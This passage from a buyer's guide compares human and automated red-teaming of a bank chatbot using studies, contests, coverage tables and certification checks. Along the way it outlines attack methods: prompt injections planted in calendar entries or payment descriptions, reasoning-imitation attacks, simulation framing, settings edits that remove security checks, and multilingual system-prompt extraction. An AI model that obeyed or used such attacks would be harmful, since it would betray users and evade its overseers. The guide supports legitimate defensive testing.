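| An attempt | 4,214 of 214,271 | 1.97% |
| A pair | 3,233 of 6,627 | 48.79% |
| A pair worked only by hand | 2,992 of 6,280 | 47.6% |
| A pair with any automation | 241 of 347 | 69.5% |
| A pair with automation only | 123 of 160 | 76.9% |
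| A pair with both methods | 118 of 187 | 63.1% |

The rates for pairs are K-try rates, and K was much larger for automated work. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The larger average cannot be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the study's total. The study's other figures imply an average closer to 70. If every attempt had a 1.97% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 15% with 8 attempts and 75% with 70. The number of attempts alone could therefore explain a gap this large.

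Automated tools can keep trying after most people would have given up, which is still an advantage for a buyer. In one challenge, an automated session failed 613 times before a misspelt table name in a database query got the model to reveal its secret.

People who succeeded by hand were often faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solutions. The paper reports this as 5.2 times faster, but the medians give a ratio of nearly eight. One user needed 12 attempts, and in the last one asked the model to write out the answer to a riddle so that the user could guess the riddle. But the speed comparison favours manual work, because a user who can solve a challenge by hand in two minutes has no reason to write a program.

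### Who chose to automate?

The Crucible users chose their own methods, so the two groups may have differed in more than their use of automation. People who write an attack program are probably more skilled and more determined than those who type a few messages and leave. The labels add to this problem. The researchers' first rules marked sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. A classifier and two language models then refined the labels, and the number of requests was the classifier's most important feature. Someone who gave up after five messages therefore almost always counted as a manual failure.

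Other effects make automation look worse. Some users wrote a program only after failing by hand, which may be why the pairs with both methods succeeded less often than those with automation only. The authors recommend combining human creativity with automation. This may be good advice, but their success rates do not show that the combination works best.

The choice of challenges, at least, does not seem to explain the gap. If the pairs that used automation had succeeded at each challenge's manual rate, about 48% of them would have succeeded, almost the same as the overall manual rate. This check is rough because most challenges had fewer than 20 automated pairs.

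The study is also a poor guide to choosing between professional vendors. Many of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, both old, weak models. The users were members of the public, and 41% never solved a challenge. People also chose the strategies for the automated attacks and wrote or adapted the programs, so the study mostly compares people who used programs with people who didn't.

Dreadnode, the security firm that runs Crucible, has built an automated red-teaming agent. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the firm's paper on the agent, reports 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85%. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, nobody has formally compared the agent with expert humans. One of the paper's authors told the site that skilled people still did better at long-range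 reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and systems with little history of attacks.

### A contest with over 500 participants

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. They also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Contestants used prompt injections, such as a note in a calendar entry, to attack AI agents doing simulated office tasks. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the static attack succeeded in none.

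The team's automated search had also attempted 29 of these scenarios. It broke 69% of them within 800 queries, while the contestants as a group broke all of them. But the group gets credit for a scenario if any one of up to several hundred people broke it, whereas the search had only one run at each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. The contest therefore shows that a large crowd can beat one run of a program, but it doesn't show that a typical expert can.

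Nasr and colleagues point out that repeated runs would probably have helped the search, and that contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest's organisers came from HackAPrompt, which runs such competitions, so they also had a commercial interest in the question.

Automated attackers have improved greatly since then. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained by having it attack other models while those models learned to resist. They tested it on scenarios from the Gray Swan contest in which agents had to conceal the harm from the user. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when it wrote a single attack per scenario, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans did. GPT-Red also devised an attack that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the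 attacker's instructions as its own earlier thoughts.

The best software now outperforms human contestants on this kind of task. But a vendor's platform may not, because it could use a much weaker attacker. OpenAI also gave GPT-Red its goals during training and usually chose where its text would appear, whereas a buyer may not know which goals to set.

### Harms missing from the list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that automated tools search a fixed list of harms better than people do, but he objects that searching the list harder does not reveal which harms are missing from it. He argues that noticing a missing harm usually takes someone who knows a setting where it occurs. Suppose the bank's list of frauds omits a scam aimed at migrants who send money home. A platform could run every attack on the list a thousand times without finding the scam,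 while a tester from that community might think of it on the first day.

He gives examples from other fields. For years, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A later study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. In both cases, a more careful version of the same test would not have revealed the problem.

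Developers can learn about missing harms from incidents after launch and add them to the list. Gaikwad says this helps, but that it depends on whose complaints reach the developer. Incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they record some people's problems much more often than others'.

To test whether English-language tests miss failures, he sent 75 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, excluding copyright requests, to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. He sent them in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small classifier marked none of the 75 English replies as unsafe, but it marked 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%) as unsafe. Of those 35, 24 came from the 25 requests per language that included extra context.

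A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the classifier that judged the replies could have produced it by raising more false alarms in the other languages than in English. No native speaker checked the verdicts, and translation errors may have changed some of the requests. The 375 replies are also not independent, because they answer the same 75 requests in five languages.

The probe also supports only part of Gaikwad's argument. It suggests that English tests miss failures in other languages, which is a good reason for the bank to reconsider its English-only scope. But the harms came from an existing English list, and software did the translating, attacking and judging. A person had to decide to add the languages, but automation then found the failures without help from anyone who spoke them.

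A list can limit human testers just as much. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five human red-teaming exercises, rewrote them to name different harms, and gave them to an AI attacker. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). The researchers conclude that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions left out. The attacker was a model, so the effect on people may differ, but consultants paid to test six listed frauds will probably spend their time on those six. Gaikwad's remedy is to involve testers from outside the developers' own setting. Hiring people instead of buying software does not guarantee that.

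### Can agents find weaknesses that nobody listed?

The strongest 2026 evidence against Gaikwad comes from systems that form their own hypotheses about why a target fails. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that attacked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models. The system writes a hypothesis about a weakness, along with the evidence that would refute it. It then designs an attack, runs it and compares the agent's actions with the hypothesis. It keeps a hypothesis only after at least three confirmations, few enough refutations and at least one successful attack.

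This process produced 117 explanations, which the researchers sorted into eight families. One is that an agent may accept a user's claim to own something without checking it. Another is that several individually harmless edits to a settings file can together remove a security check. On test cases the system had not seen, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time with one try each, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method.

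Part of that lead may come from the stronger models behind the new system. When Mao and colleagues gave it the same model as its competitors and attacked a single target model, it tied with the best of them on one benchmark, led by about one percentage point on another and led by about 11 points on the third. Fixes aimed at the conditions identified in the explanations lowered the success rate on one benchmark by 41 points.

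In these experiments, however, each benchmark fixed the harmful goal, the places where an attacker could act, and the rule for success. The system worked out on its own how an agent could come to cause a listed harm, but it did not add new harms. Several of its attack families, such as false claims of authority and fictional framing, were already familiar.

Other systems automate more of the work. Microsoft researchers generated 30,000 attack strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles to move beyond well-known tricks, and found that the odder strategies consistently worked even on leading models. This approach produces new methods of attack but no new harms. *X-AgentRed* (2026) comes closer to what Gaikwad says is missing. Its agent reads the descriptions of 914 tools, works out what damage each could do, and links them into scenarios that no person wrote. For a bank, such a system might discover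 that changing a phone number makes a later transfer easier to approve. But X-AgentRed still builds its scenarios around harms from a stated list.

These results refute the idea that automated tools can only replay known attacks, but they don't refute Gaikwad's main claim. He says it would count against his claim if an automated attacker started from an English-centred list and found harms specific to other settings as often as people from those settings do. None of these systems was tested this way. His claim may still be too strong, since a buyer can ask a capable model which harms a list omits. The bank should try this and also ask its fraud staff and customers.

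### A fair comparison of two vendors

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordinary penetration testing, offers a useful model. Ten professionals and several AI agents tested the same university network of about 8,000 machines, using the same type of virtual machine. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS. The better of its two versions came second overall, and nine of its 11 findings were valid.

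The details matter more to a buyer than the ranking. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals could not open in their browsers, but it also reported failed logins as successful. The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour in model fees, about the same as a professional. The advertised $18 an hour is the cost of the other version, which came seventh.

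The scoring rule also affected the result. Lin and colleagues gave points for both severity and technical difficulty. On severity alone, the overall winner would have come fourth. A bank should leave difficulty out, because thieves will use simple attacks as readily as clever ones.

Suppose the bank wants to compare a team of consultants with an automated platform. It could run the trial as follows:

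- Each vendor gets its own identical copy of the chatbot, with the same model version, fictional customers, documents and permissions.
- Both receive the same written instructions. These list the harms that worry the bank and also invite findings outside the list, which the bank counts separately.
- Both have the same total budget in money and the same deadline. Equal numbers of attempts would handicap the platform, whose attempts are cheap, and equal hours would ignore differences in price.
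- A bank employee rewrites the findings in one format and removes the vendors' names. Other staff then reproduce each finding, merge those with the same underlying cause, and rate severity without knowing who reported it.

The results might look like this, with invented figures.

| | Consultants | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 14 | 240 |
| Findings confirmed | 12 | 150 |
| Distinct weaknesses | 9 | 12 |
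| Critical | 2 | 1 |
| High | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 |
| Low | 1 | 6 |
| Weaknesses outside the bank's list | 2 | 0 |

The platform reported 17 times as many findings as the consultants but only a third more distinct weaknesses, half of them minor. If each reported finding takes 20 minutes to check, the bank would spend about 5 hours on the consultants' report and 80 on the platform's. The bank should add the cost of that time to each service's price.

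A single score would hide most of this. The consultants score higher, 42 to 39, with the severity weights that Lin and colleagues used (8 for critical, 5 for high, 3 for medium and 2 for low), but the platform scores higher, 34 to 33, with flatter weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2. The bank should therefore compare the counts at each level and decide beforehand which levels matter most.

One trial is also a small sample. The difference between two critical findings and one could easily be luck, and a different consultant might have found none or four. The bank can rerun the platform cheaply to see how much its results vary, as long as the extra runs come out of the same budget. But even 30 runs per tool, the minimum Erdem recommends, can reliably detect only large differences, such as a success rate of 50% versus 86%. The consultants cannot repeat the test because they already know the answers, so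 the bank would need a second team or a different chatbot.

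## How much of the system did the test cover?

A bank can compare two vendors' findings to count the weaknesses that each one found, but not those that both missed. A vendor might offer a coverage figure as reassurance, such as "100% of attack categories tested", but the figure's usefulness depends on how good the vendor's list of categories is.

### A percentage needs a list

Coverage is the share of possible targets that a test examined, so "complete coverage" means nothing without a list of those targets. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Nobody has fully mapped that surface. The paper also repeats two common criticisms of the lists that testers use instead: developers' lists favour the developers' own categories over those that users might name, and published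 lists are too general for most engagements.

The choice of list can change the percentage greatly. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses 932 research papers to sort 507 types of attack into a table with four rows for attackers' targets and six columns for the defences that attacks get around. Three public benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) covered at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. But those six cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, or 81%, so a vendor running the same three benchmarks could quote either figure. Even 25% is generous, because HarmBench is counted as covering four cells, which hold 364 attack types, with only 18 attack methods. None of the three benchmarks tests attacks that slow a service down or run up its costs.

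Research papers often measure "coverage" by counting only the categories in which an attack succeeded. Wei and colleagues, for example, score their system by how many of six threat categories it "activated". A thorough test of a secure chatbot would score badly on such a measure. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), which measures coverage across policies and languages, acknowledges that a higher score may mean a better tester or a less safe target. The bank should therefore ask for the number of attempts in each category as well as the number of successes.

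### A coverage table for the bank's chatbot

The bank can write its own list by going through who uses the chatbot, what it reads and what it can do. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 conversations, with each conversation counted once in every row.

| | Conversations on each item |
|---|---|
| Harm | Hijacked account 420, stolen money 310, leaked data 240, illicit payments 20, wrong advice 10, service outage 0 |
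| Attack route | Chat messages 930, payment descriptions 60, uploaded documents 10, help pages 0 |
| Language | English 1,000, Spanish 0, Tagalog 0 |
| User role | Stranger with stolen details 700, verified customer 240, payer 60 |
| Tool | Change phone number 450, list transactions 300, transfer money 240, search fee documents 9, freeze card 1 |
| Memory | New account 990, account with stored facts 10 |
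| Length | One message 900, two to ten messages 80, longer 20 |

The counts for Spanish and Tagalog are zero because the bank limited the test to English. Gaikwad's multilingual probe gave one reason to reconsider that limit. Another is that attackers can use languages their victims don't speak. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to extract secrets from many models' instructions. Of its 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, sometimes just through a request for a translation. Most of these were in French, but only because the agent tried French first and the study counted one success per model. Since counts can depend on the order of testing and the counting method, the bank should not conclude that a row is the weakest because it has many findings.

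A vendor could tick every item in the table with six conversations, because each conversation ticks one item in each of the seven rows. Testing every harm with every tool would take at least 30. The lists allow 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 6,480 full combinations. Many make no sense, but some of the worst failures need a particular combination. For example, text in a payment description does nothing until a customer asks about transactions. The bank should name the combinations that worry it most and give each its own line.

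### One conversation about freezing a card

The card-freezing tool and the phone-number tool would get the same tick on a checklist, but if every attack failed, the evidence for each would be very different. After 450 independent failed attacks, the bank could be 95% confident that attacks like those tested succeed less than 0.7% of the time. With only 20 failed attacks, the limit is 14%, and with one it is 95%, so the single conversation about freezing a card shows almost nothing.

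Even 450 conversations may be worth less than they seem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction gives the approximate number of independent attempts:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the average number per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If the 450 conversations came from 18 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ was 0.1, they would be worth about 132 independent ones.

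Kaur also counts an expert's whole campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because the expert bases each message on the last reply. But one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. It would then be nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 clean results from fixed prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a system's harm rate was 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The campaign success rates here are illustrative, and a vendor would have to measure its own on systems with known flaws.

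A general search may also abandon a technique before exhausting it. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was restricted to one technique, faking the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%.

### Fifty testers for an hour or five for ten

A buyer with a fixed budget has to trade breadth against depth. The textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab compares two 50-hour plans, one with 50 testers who each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack and one with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. The larger group better represents the range of possible attacks, but the experts produce the harder attacks needed to tell a fairly robust system from a very robust one.

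The bank's table has 24 pairs of harm and attack route. Spread evenly, 50 hours would give each pair about two hours, hardly enough to build the chatbot's trust over a long conversation. Five experts could use the 50 hours to test five pairs for ten hours each, but would leave the other 19 untested. A sensible compromise is to test every pair briefly, then spend the remaining time where the harm would be worst or the chatbot came close to failing. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar approach for choosing which prompts to repeat, using the pattern of early failures to predict which of the remaining prompts deserve more tries.

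Judging a vendor by its success rate would discourage broad testing. In another study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a search that only refined attacks that already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time but found only 24 unique vulnerabilities. A search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

The vendor and the bank should settle the trade-off in writing before the test. According to the Stanford chapter, a test specification has four parts, which for the bank might look like this:

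- The categories of attack, such as the harms and routes in the table.
- The minimum number of test cases in each category. The bank might require 50 conversations for every tool, including the one that freezes cards.
- The mix of difficulty within each category, from public jailbreaks to attacks that take an expert a day.
- The rules for deciding what counts as a failure, such as a changed phone number in the database.

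The bank can also set quotas for conversation length. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) used 120 scenarios in each area it tested, of which 20% were single messages, 60% were longer exchanges and 20% were complex campaigns. In the invented test, 90% of the vendor's conversations were single messages.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A specification sets what the vendor will try, but flaws can remain even in well-tested rows. One way to estimate how many flaws remain comes from biology. To count the turtles in a lake, a biologist catches, marks and releases some, then makes a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, few turtles have escaped both catches.

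Suppose two teams test identical copies of the chatbot without talking to each other. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, of which 6 are on both lists, so together they have found 29. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 would imply a total of 50. This simple method is biased in small samples, so statisticians often use Chapman's version:

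estimated total = (20 + 1)(15 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 47.

About 18 flaws would then remain undiscovered, but this estimate is rough because there is so little overlap. The 95% interval for the total number of flaws runs from about 35 to 99, which would leave between 6 and 70 undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams that use the same tools are not independent. CSET explains that every red-teaming tool has a threat model built into it. The free tool Garak, for example, centres on prompt injection, so two teams that relied on it would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. If the teams had 12 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would drop to about 25. Together they would have found 23, and the bank might conclude that only two remained.

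Teams that look for different things cause the opposite error. If one team tested only payment descriptions and the other only chat messages, they might find only one flaw in common, and the estimate would rise to 167. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) therefore advise against pairing inspectors who look for different defects or who have the same specialism.

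They also simulated what happens when some defects are harder to find. Pairs of inspectors checked a software document with 30 known defects. When each inspector had a 72% chance of finding any given defect, the typical Chapman estimate was 30. When 20 of the defects were hard, with only an 8% chance of discovery, the typical estimate was 14. In that case, two inspectors would find about 12 defects on average and believe that about two were left, when the true number was 18. The estimate is too low because both inspectors tend to find the same easy defects. The same could easily happen with a chatbot, where any team can find a flaw that a public jailbreak exposes, but few would think to test a payment description.

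Studies of real inspections agree. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the method underestimates the remaining faults and proposed a correction based on past experience. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more hopeful about using Chapman's estimate only to decide whether to inspect again. It beat the usual practice of never reinspecting in most of their simulated conditions, although the decision was often right less than 70% of the time. An estimate of 18 remaining flaws would give the bank good reason to keep testing, but an estimate of two would be a poor reason to stop, because the true number could be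 higher.

### The discovery curve

With only one vendor, the bank can look at how quickly the vendor found new flaws. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws found against the number of attempts. It usually climbs steeply at first and then flattens as the vendor increasingly finds flaws it has already seen.

The flaws that the vendor has hit only once indicate how far the curve still has to climb. Suppose two platforms each record 200 successful attacks, which the bank's engineers trace to 40 distinct flaws. On one platform, 30 of the 40 flaws appeared only once. On the other, only two did. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success reveals a new flaw is

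flaws seen exactly once / total successes.

That gives 30/200, or 15%, for the first platform and 2/200, or 1%, for the second. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, takes the reciprocal of this figure to predict how long the next discovery will take. The bank should expect a new flaw after about seven more successful attempts on the first platform and 100 on the second. If only 4% of attempts succeed, that means about 170 attempts in total on the first and 2,500 on the second.

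*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how much a language model knows. It explains that rare items are informative because anything that has appeared only once or twice probably has a low chance of appearing, and many similar items have likely not appeared yet.

This estimate gives the chance of encountering a new flaw, not the number of flaws left. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) that this chance is what matters when releasing ordinary software, because ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. A bank also has to consider thieves, who may search the obscure menu for defects.

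The estimate is also an upper bound only on average. When the two researchers simulated samples of 25 reports from software with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate averaged 29% and the true chance averaged 28%, but the estimate was below the true value in almost half the samples.

A more practical obstacle is that the formula requires a count of how often the vendor hit each flaw. Vendors usually remove duplicates from their reports, so each flaw appears once and the formula would always give 100%. The bank therefore needs the full log of successful attacks.

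Even with the log, a flat curve may only show that the vendor's method has reached its limit. A platform that replays a fixed library of attacks will stop finding new flaws once it reaches the end of the library, however many the chatbot still has. The bank can check by asking the vendor to switch to another technique, language or tool. If the curve climbs again, the earlier plateau was due to the method.

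### What counts as one flaw?

Overlap estimates and discovery curves both depend on how the engineers count. Researchers have the same trouble counting attacks. Iyer and colleagues reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct attacks and found one method, GCG, under 29 names.

The table applies three counting rules to the same two teams' work, with invented figures. The middle row is the example used above.

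| What counts as one flaw | First team | Second team | Shared | Found in total | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each successful prompt | 60 | 45 | 5 | 100 | 467 | 367 |
| Each technique used against a particular tool | 20 | 15 | 6 | 29 | 47 | 18 |
| Each missing check in the software | 8 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

Counting each prompt as a separate flaw makes the chatbot seem to have many undiscovered flaws, mostly because two teams rarely choose the same words. Counting each missing check as one flaw helps the engineers, who may be able to fix several findings at once, but it can hide differences between attacks that need separate fixes. The bank should choose a rule before the test and have its own staff apply it to both reports. It also helps to have two people sort the findings separately, because even careful sorters disagree. When two people classified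 the same 115 attacks for Iyer and colleagues, they chose the same cell of the table 86% of the time.

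## Which signs of tester expertise can a buyer check?

A coverage table records how many attacks a vendor tried on each part of a system, but not how good they were. Fifty conversations about freezing a card are a better test if the tester knows how fraudsters work than if the tester pastes in old jailbreaks. The bank usually has to choose a vendor before it has any results to judge, so it looks for signs of expertise, such as certificates and contest rankings.

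A sign of expertise is useful if the buyer can verify it and strong testers can get it much more easily than weak ones. As an invented example, suppose that half of all testers are strong. If 80% of strong testers and 20% of weak ones can pass an exam, a pass raises the chance that a tester is strong from 50% to 80%. If 90% of strong testers and 70% of weak ones can pass, it raises the chance only to 56%. The buyer should therefore ask who would fail an exam.

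### Three certificates

Certificates with similar names can require very different work. The table covers three current ones: OSAI, from the training company OffSec; COAE, which Hack The Box announced in April in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026); and COASP, which EC-Council describes in its *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint*. The marking rule for COAE comes from Hack The Box's *Academy Certifications*, and the rule for COASP comes from EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*.

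| | OSAI | COAE | COASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into a mock company's network through AI systems and ordinary software | Assess the AI systems of a simulated company | Answer 65 multiple-choice and 5 practical questions |
| Time | 24 hours, then 24 more for a report | 7 days | 6 hours |
| To pass | 75 of 100 points, which depend on both the attacks and the report | A minimum score and a "commercial-grade" report | 60% to 85%, depending on the version of the exam |

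The OSAI exam would be hard to pass without skill in attacking AI. Going by OffSec's points for each type of machine, AI-related targets carry 75 of the 100 points, so a conventional hacker who ignored them could get 25 at most. Candidates must write a report that lets a competent reader repeat every attack by copying and pasting, and the bank's engineers need the same kind of report. A supervisor watches candidates remotely.

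Candidates may use any tools, and OffSec strongly encourages them to use AI. OffSec bans chatbots in most of its other exams because it considers them similar to help from another person. Allowing AI makes the exam more like real work, but a pass reflects the combined ability of a person and a model. As models improve, weaker testers may be able to pass.

COAE covers more machine learning. In *Retex*, an account of earning the certificate, Billières describes the exam as unsupervised, so a buyer can be less sure that the holder did the work alone. The bank could ask the holder in an interview to explain an attack of the kind the exam covers.

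COASP is weaker evidence of practical skill, although EC-Council calls it "hands-on". If all 70 questions count equally, a candidate could get every practical question wrong and still score 93%. Correct multiple-choice answers may show that a candidate knows what prompt injection is, but a person can learn that from a book without ever carrying out an attack.

The names of certificates are a poor guide to their difficulty, and two different certificates can look almost the same on a vendor's website. According to its course page, Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* has a 24-hour exam with 40 questions and two live challenges. Tonex sells a two-day course leading to the title Certified AI Red Team Professional (CAIRTP), with multiple-choice and scenario questions and a pass mark of 70%.

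The bank should confirm a certificate and its date with the issuer. AIRTP+, for example, expires after two years. OffSec's *Academic Policy* forbids holders of its certificates to use them after they expire or to imply that they cover areas outside their scope. Even a valid certificate has limited value without evidence that holders find more flaws than other testers. The OSAI exam guide and the COAE announcement provide neither that evidence nor pass rates. DSIT warned in September 2025 that the quality of certificates in AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems, was hard to establish. None of those certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body.

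### How unevenly skill is spread

Contests show how much testers differ. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 11 tasks, such as tricking a chatbot into revealing private data. Of the 504 entrants, 287 solved nothing, though some probably never tried. Of the other 217, nearly all solved the first task, but only 74 solved the last, which took several steps.

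Their figures imply that 123 entrants solved all of the first ten tasks, and 72 (59%) of them also solved the last. Another 47 tried the last task after missing at least one of the others, and only two solved it. Simple jailbreaking skill is therefore common among entrants to such contests, but a poor guide to whether someone can carry out a complicated attack.

Persistence explains part of the difference in testers' results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the top 50 of 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. If the same people led on both counts, they succeeded at about the same rate per attempt as everyone else and had more successes mainly because they tried more often.

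Inventing a widely useful attack was rarer. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. Four of the groups were each the work of a different person. The most successful of these attacks, which worked in 21 of 41 scenarios, involved telling the AI agent that it was in a simulation.

The ten professionals in the university study by Lin and colleagues also varied, making between 3 and 13 valid findings each, although the researchers had asked applicants about their certificates and published vulnerability reports before choosing them. Testers chosen partly on credentials can therefore still differ widely in output, though some of this spread may be luck because each person did only one test. Active working time did not predict success, and the study doesn't show whether certificates did.

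### What a contest ranking rewards

To interpret a ranking, a buyer needs to know how many people competed seriously. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, an entrant could finish in the top half without solving any tasks. Seventy-two entrants solved every task, so a perfect score could not distinguish the best from the merely good.

The scoring rule also matters. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, a successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it used, and the shortest successful prompt in each challenge won $200. This encouraged competitors to keep improving their attacks. But the length of a fraudster's message does not matter to a bank, and the score did not reward testing many parts of a system or explaining a flaw clearly.

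A 2024 DEF CON contest rewarded skills closer to those a bank needs. Participants had to show that a model failed in ways its documentation did not mention. The winner of the prize for best single submission, writing for CSET, describes getting the model to summarise laws that did not exist. He first submitted eight prompts, but the judges asked for 20 different ones, and his report included their success rates. The model's developers then added a warning to its documentation. A prize like this is evidence that someone can choose a harm that matters and document it.

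One high ranking may be luck, so a tester who did well in several rounds of a contest, against different models, has a more convincing record than a one-time winner. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. The bank should also ask the organiser to confirm that the contest account belongs to the tester.

### Papers, credited flaws and client logos

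A credited vulnerability report is hard for a weak tester to earn because the owner of the affected product has to confirm the flaw. The buyer should check how severe the flaws were and how closely the affected products resemble its own chatbot. Ten minor website bugs are weaker evidence that a tester can manipulate an AI agent than one serious flaw in another company's assistant. A lack of credited reports is only weak evidence against a tester, because many clients forbid testers to publish their findings.

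A buyer can easily check that a tester has published research, but it may be harder to check what the tester contributed. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues has 31 authors. According to its statement of contributions, Gray Swan ran the contest, built the benchmark and wrote the report, while OpenAI gave feedback on the paper, so several authors may not have carried out any of the attacks. A bank can ask a tester which experiments they ran and what they would do differently when testing a chatbot that moves money.

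Former employers are weaker evidence, because a tester may have spent three years at a leading AI company working on something other than red-teaming. A client's logo shows at most that the client once bought something from the vendor, perhaps a half-day workshop. Testimonials can be even vaguer. On Learn Prompting's certification page, a former OpenAI manager says the company's people "do a great job", which is no evidence of how well certificate holders test. A phone call to a former client is more useful if the buyer asks who did the work and whether the client's engineers could reproduce the findings.

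### The people who will do the work

A vendor's best-known researcher may have an excellent record but never test the bank's chatbot. If a firm has 20 testers and assigns two at random to each job, each tester works on only 10% of jobs. The famous one may work on fewer, since conference talks and sales meetings also take time. Because skill varies so much between testers, a buyer can infer little about the other 19 from that person's record.

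The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the make-up of a red team can significantly influence the results, including the range of risks it examines. The contract should therefore name the testers, state roughly how many hours each will work, and let the bank approve any replacement. Otherwise the vendor could win the job by offering its strongest testers and then assign its newest ones.

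### Which expertise does the job need?

A tester can be excellent in one field and a beginner in another. Billières found that his penetration testing experience carried over well to attacks on AI applications, but he had to learn the mathematics behind attacks on the models themselves. In one such attack, the tester calculates tiny changes to an image's pixels that make the model misread it, although a person sees no difference. The bank would need that skill if it used its own model to check photographs of identity cards. For a chatbot built on another company's model, it would probably get more from a tester who understands logins, payment software and how they connect.

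Testers also need knowledge of languages and cultures. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described attacking models with sentences that switch language from phrase to phrase, which can work even when a model is safe in each language separately. None of the 22 practitioners in that study reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, law and ethics.

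People without a technical background can produce successful attacks. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups each spent up to 45 minutes trying to draw harmful replies from a model, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. That figure does not show they did better than outsiders would have. Gaikwad gives a stronger reason to include such people, which is that they may notice harms missing from the list.

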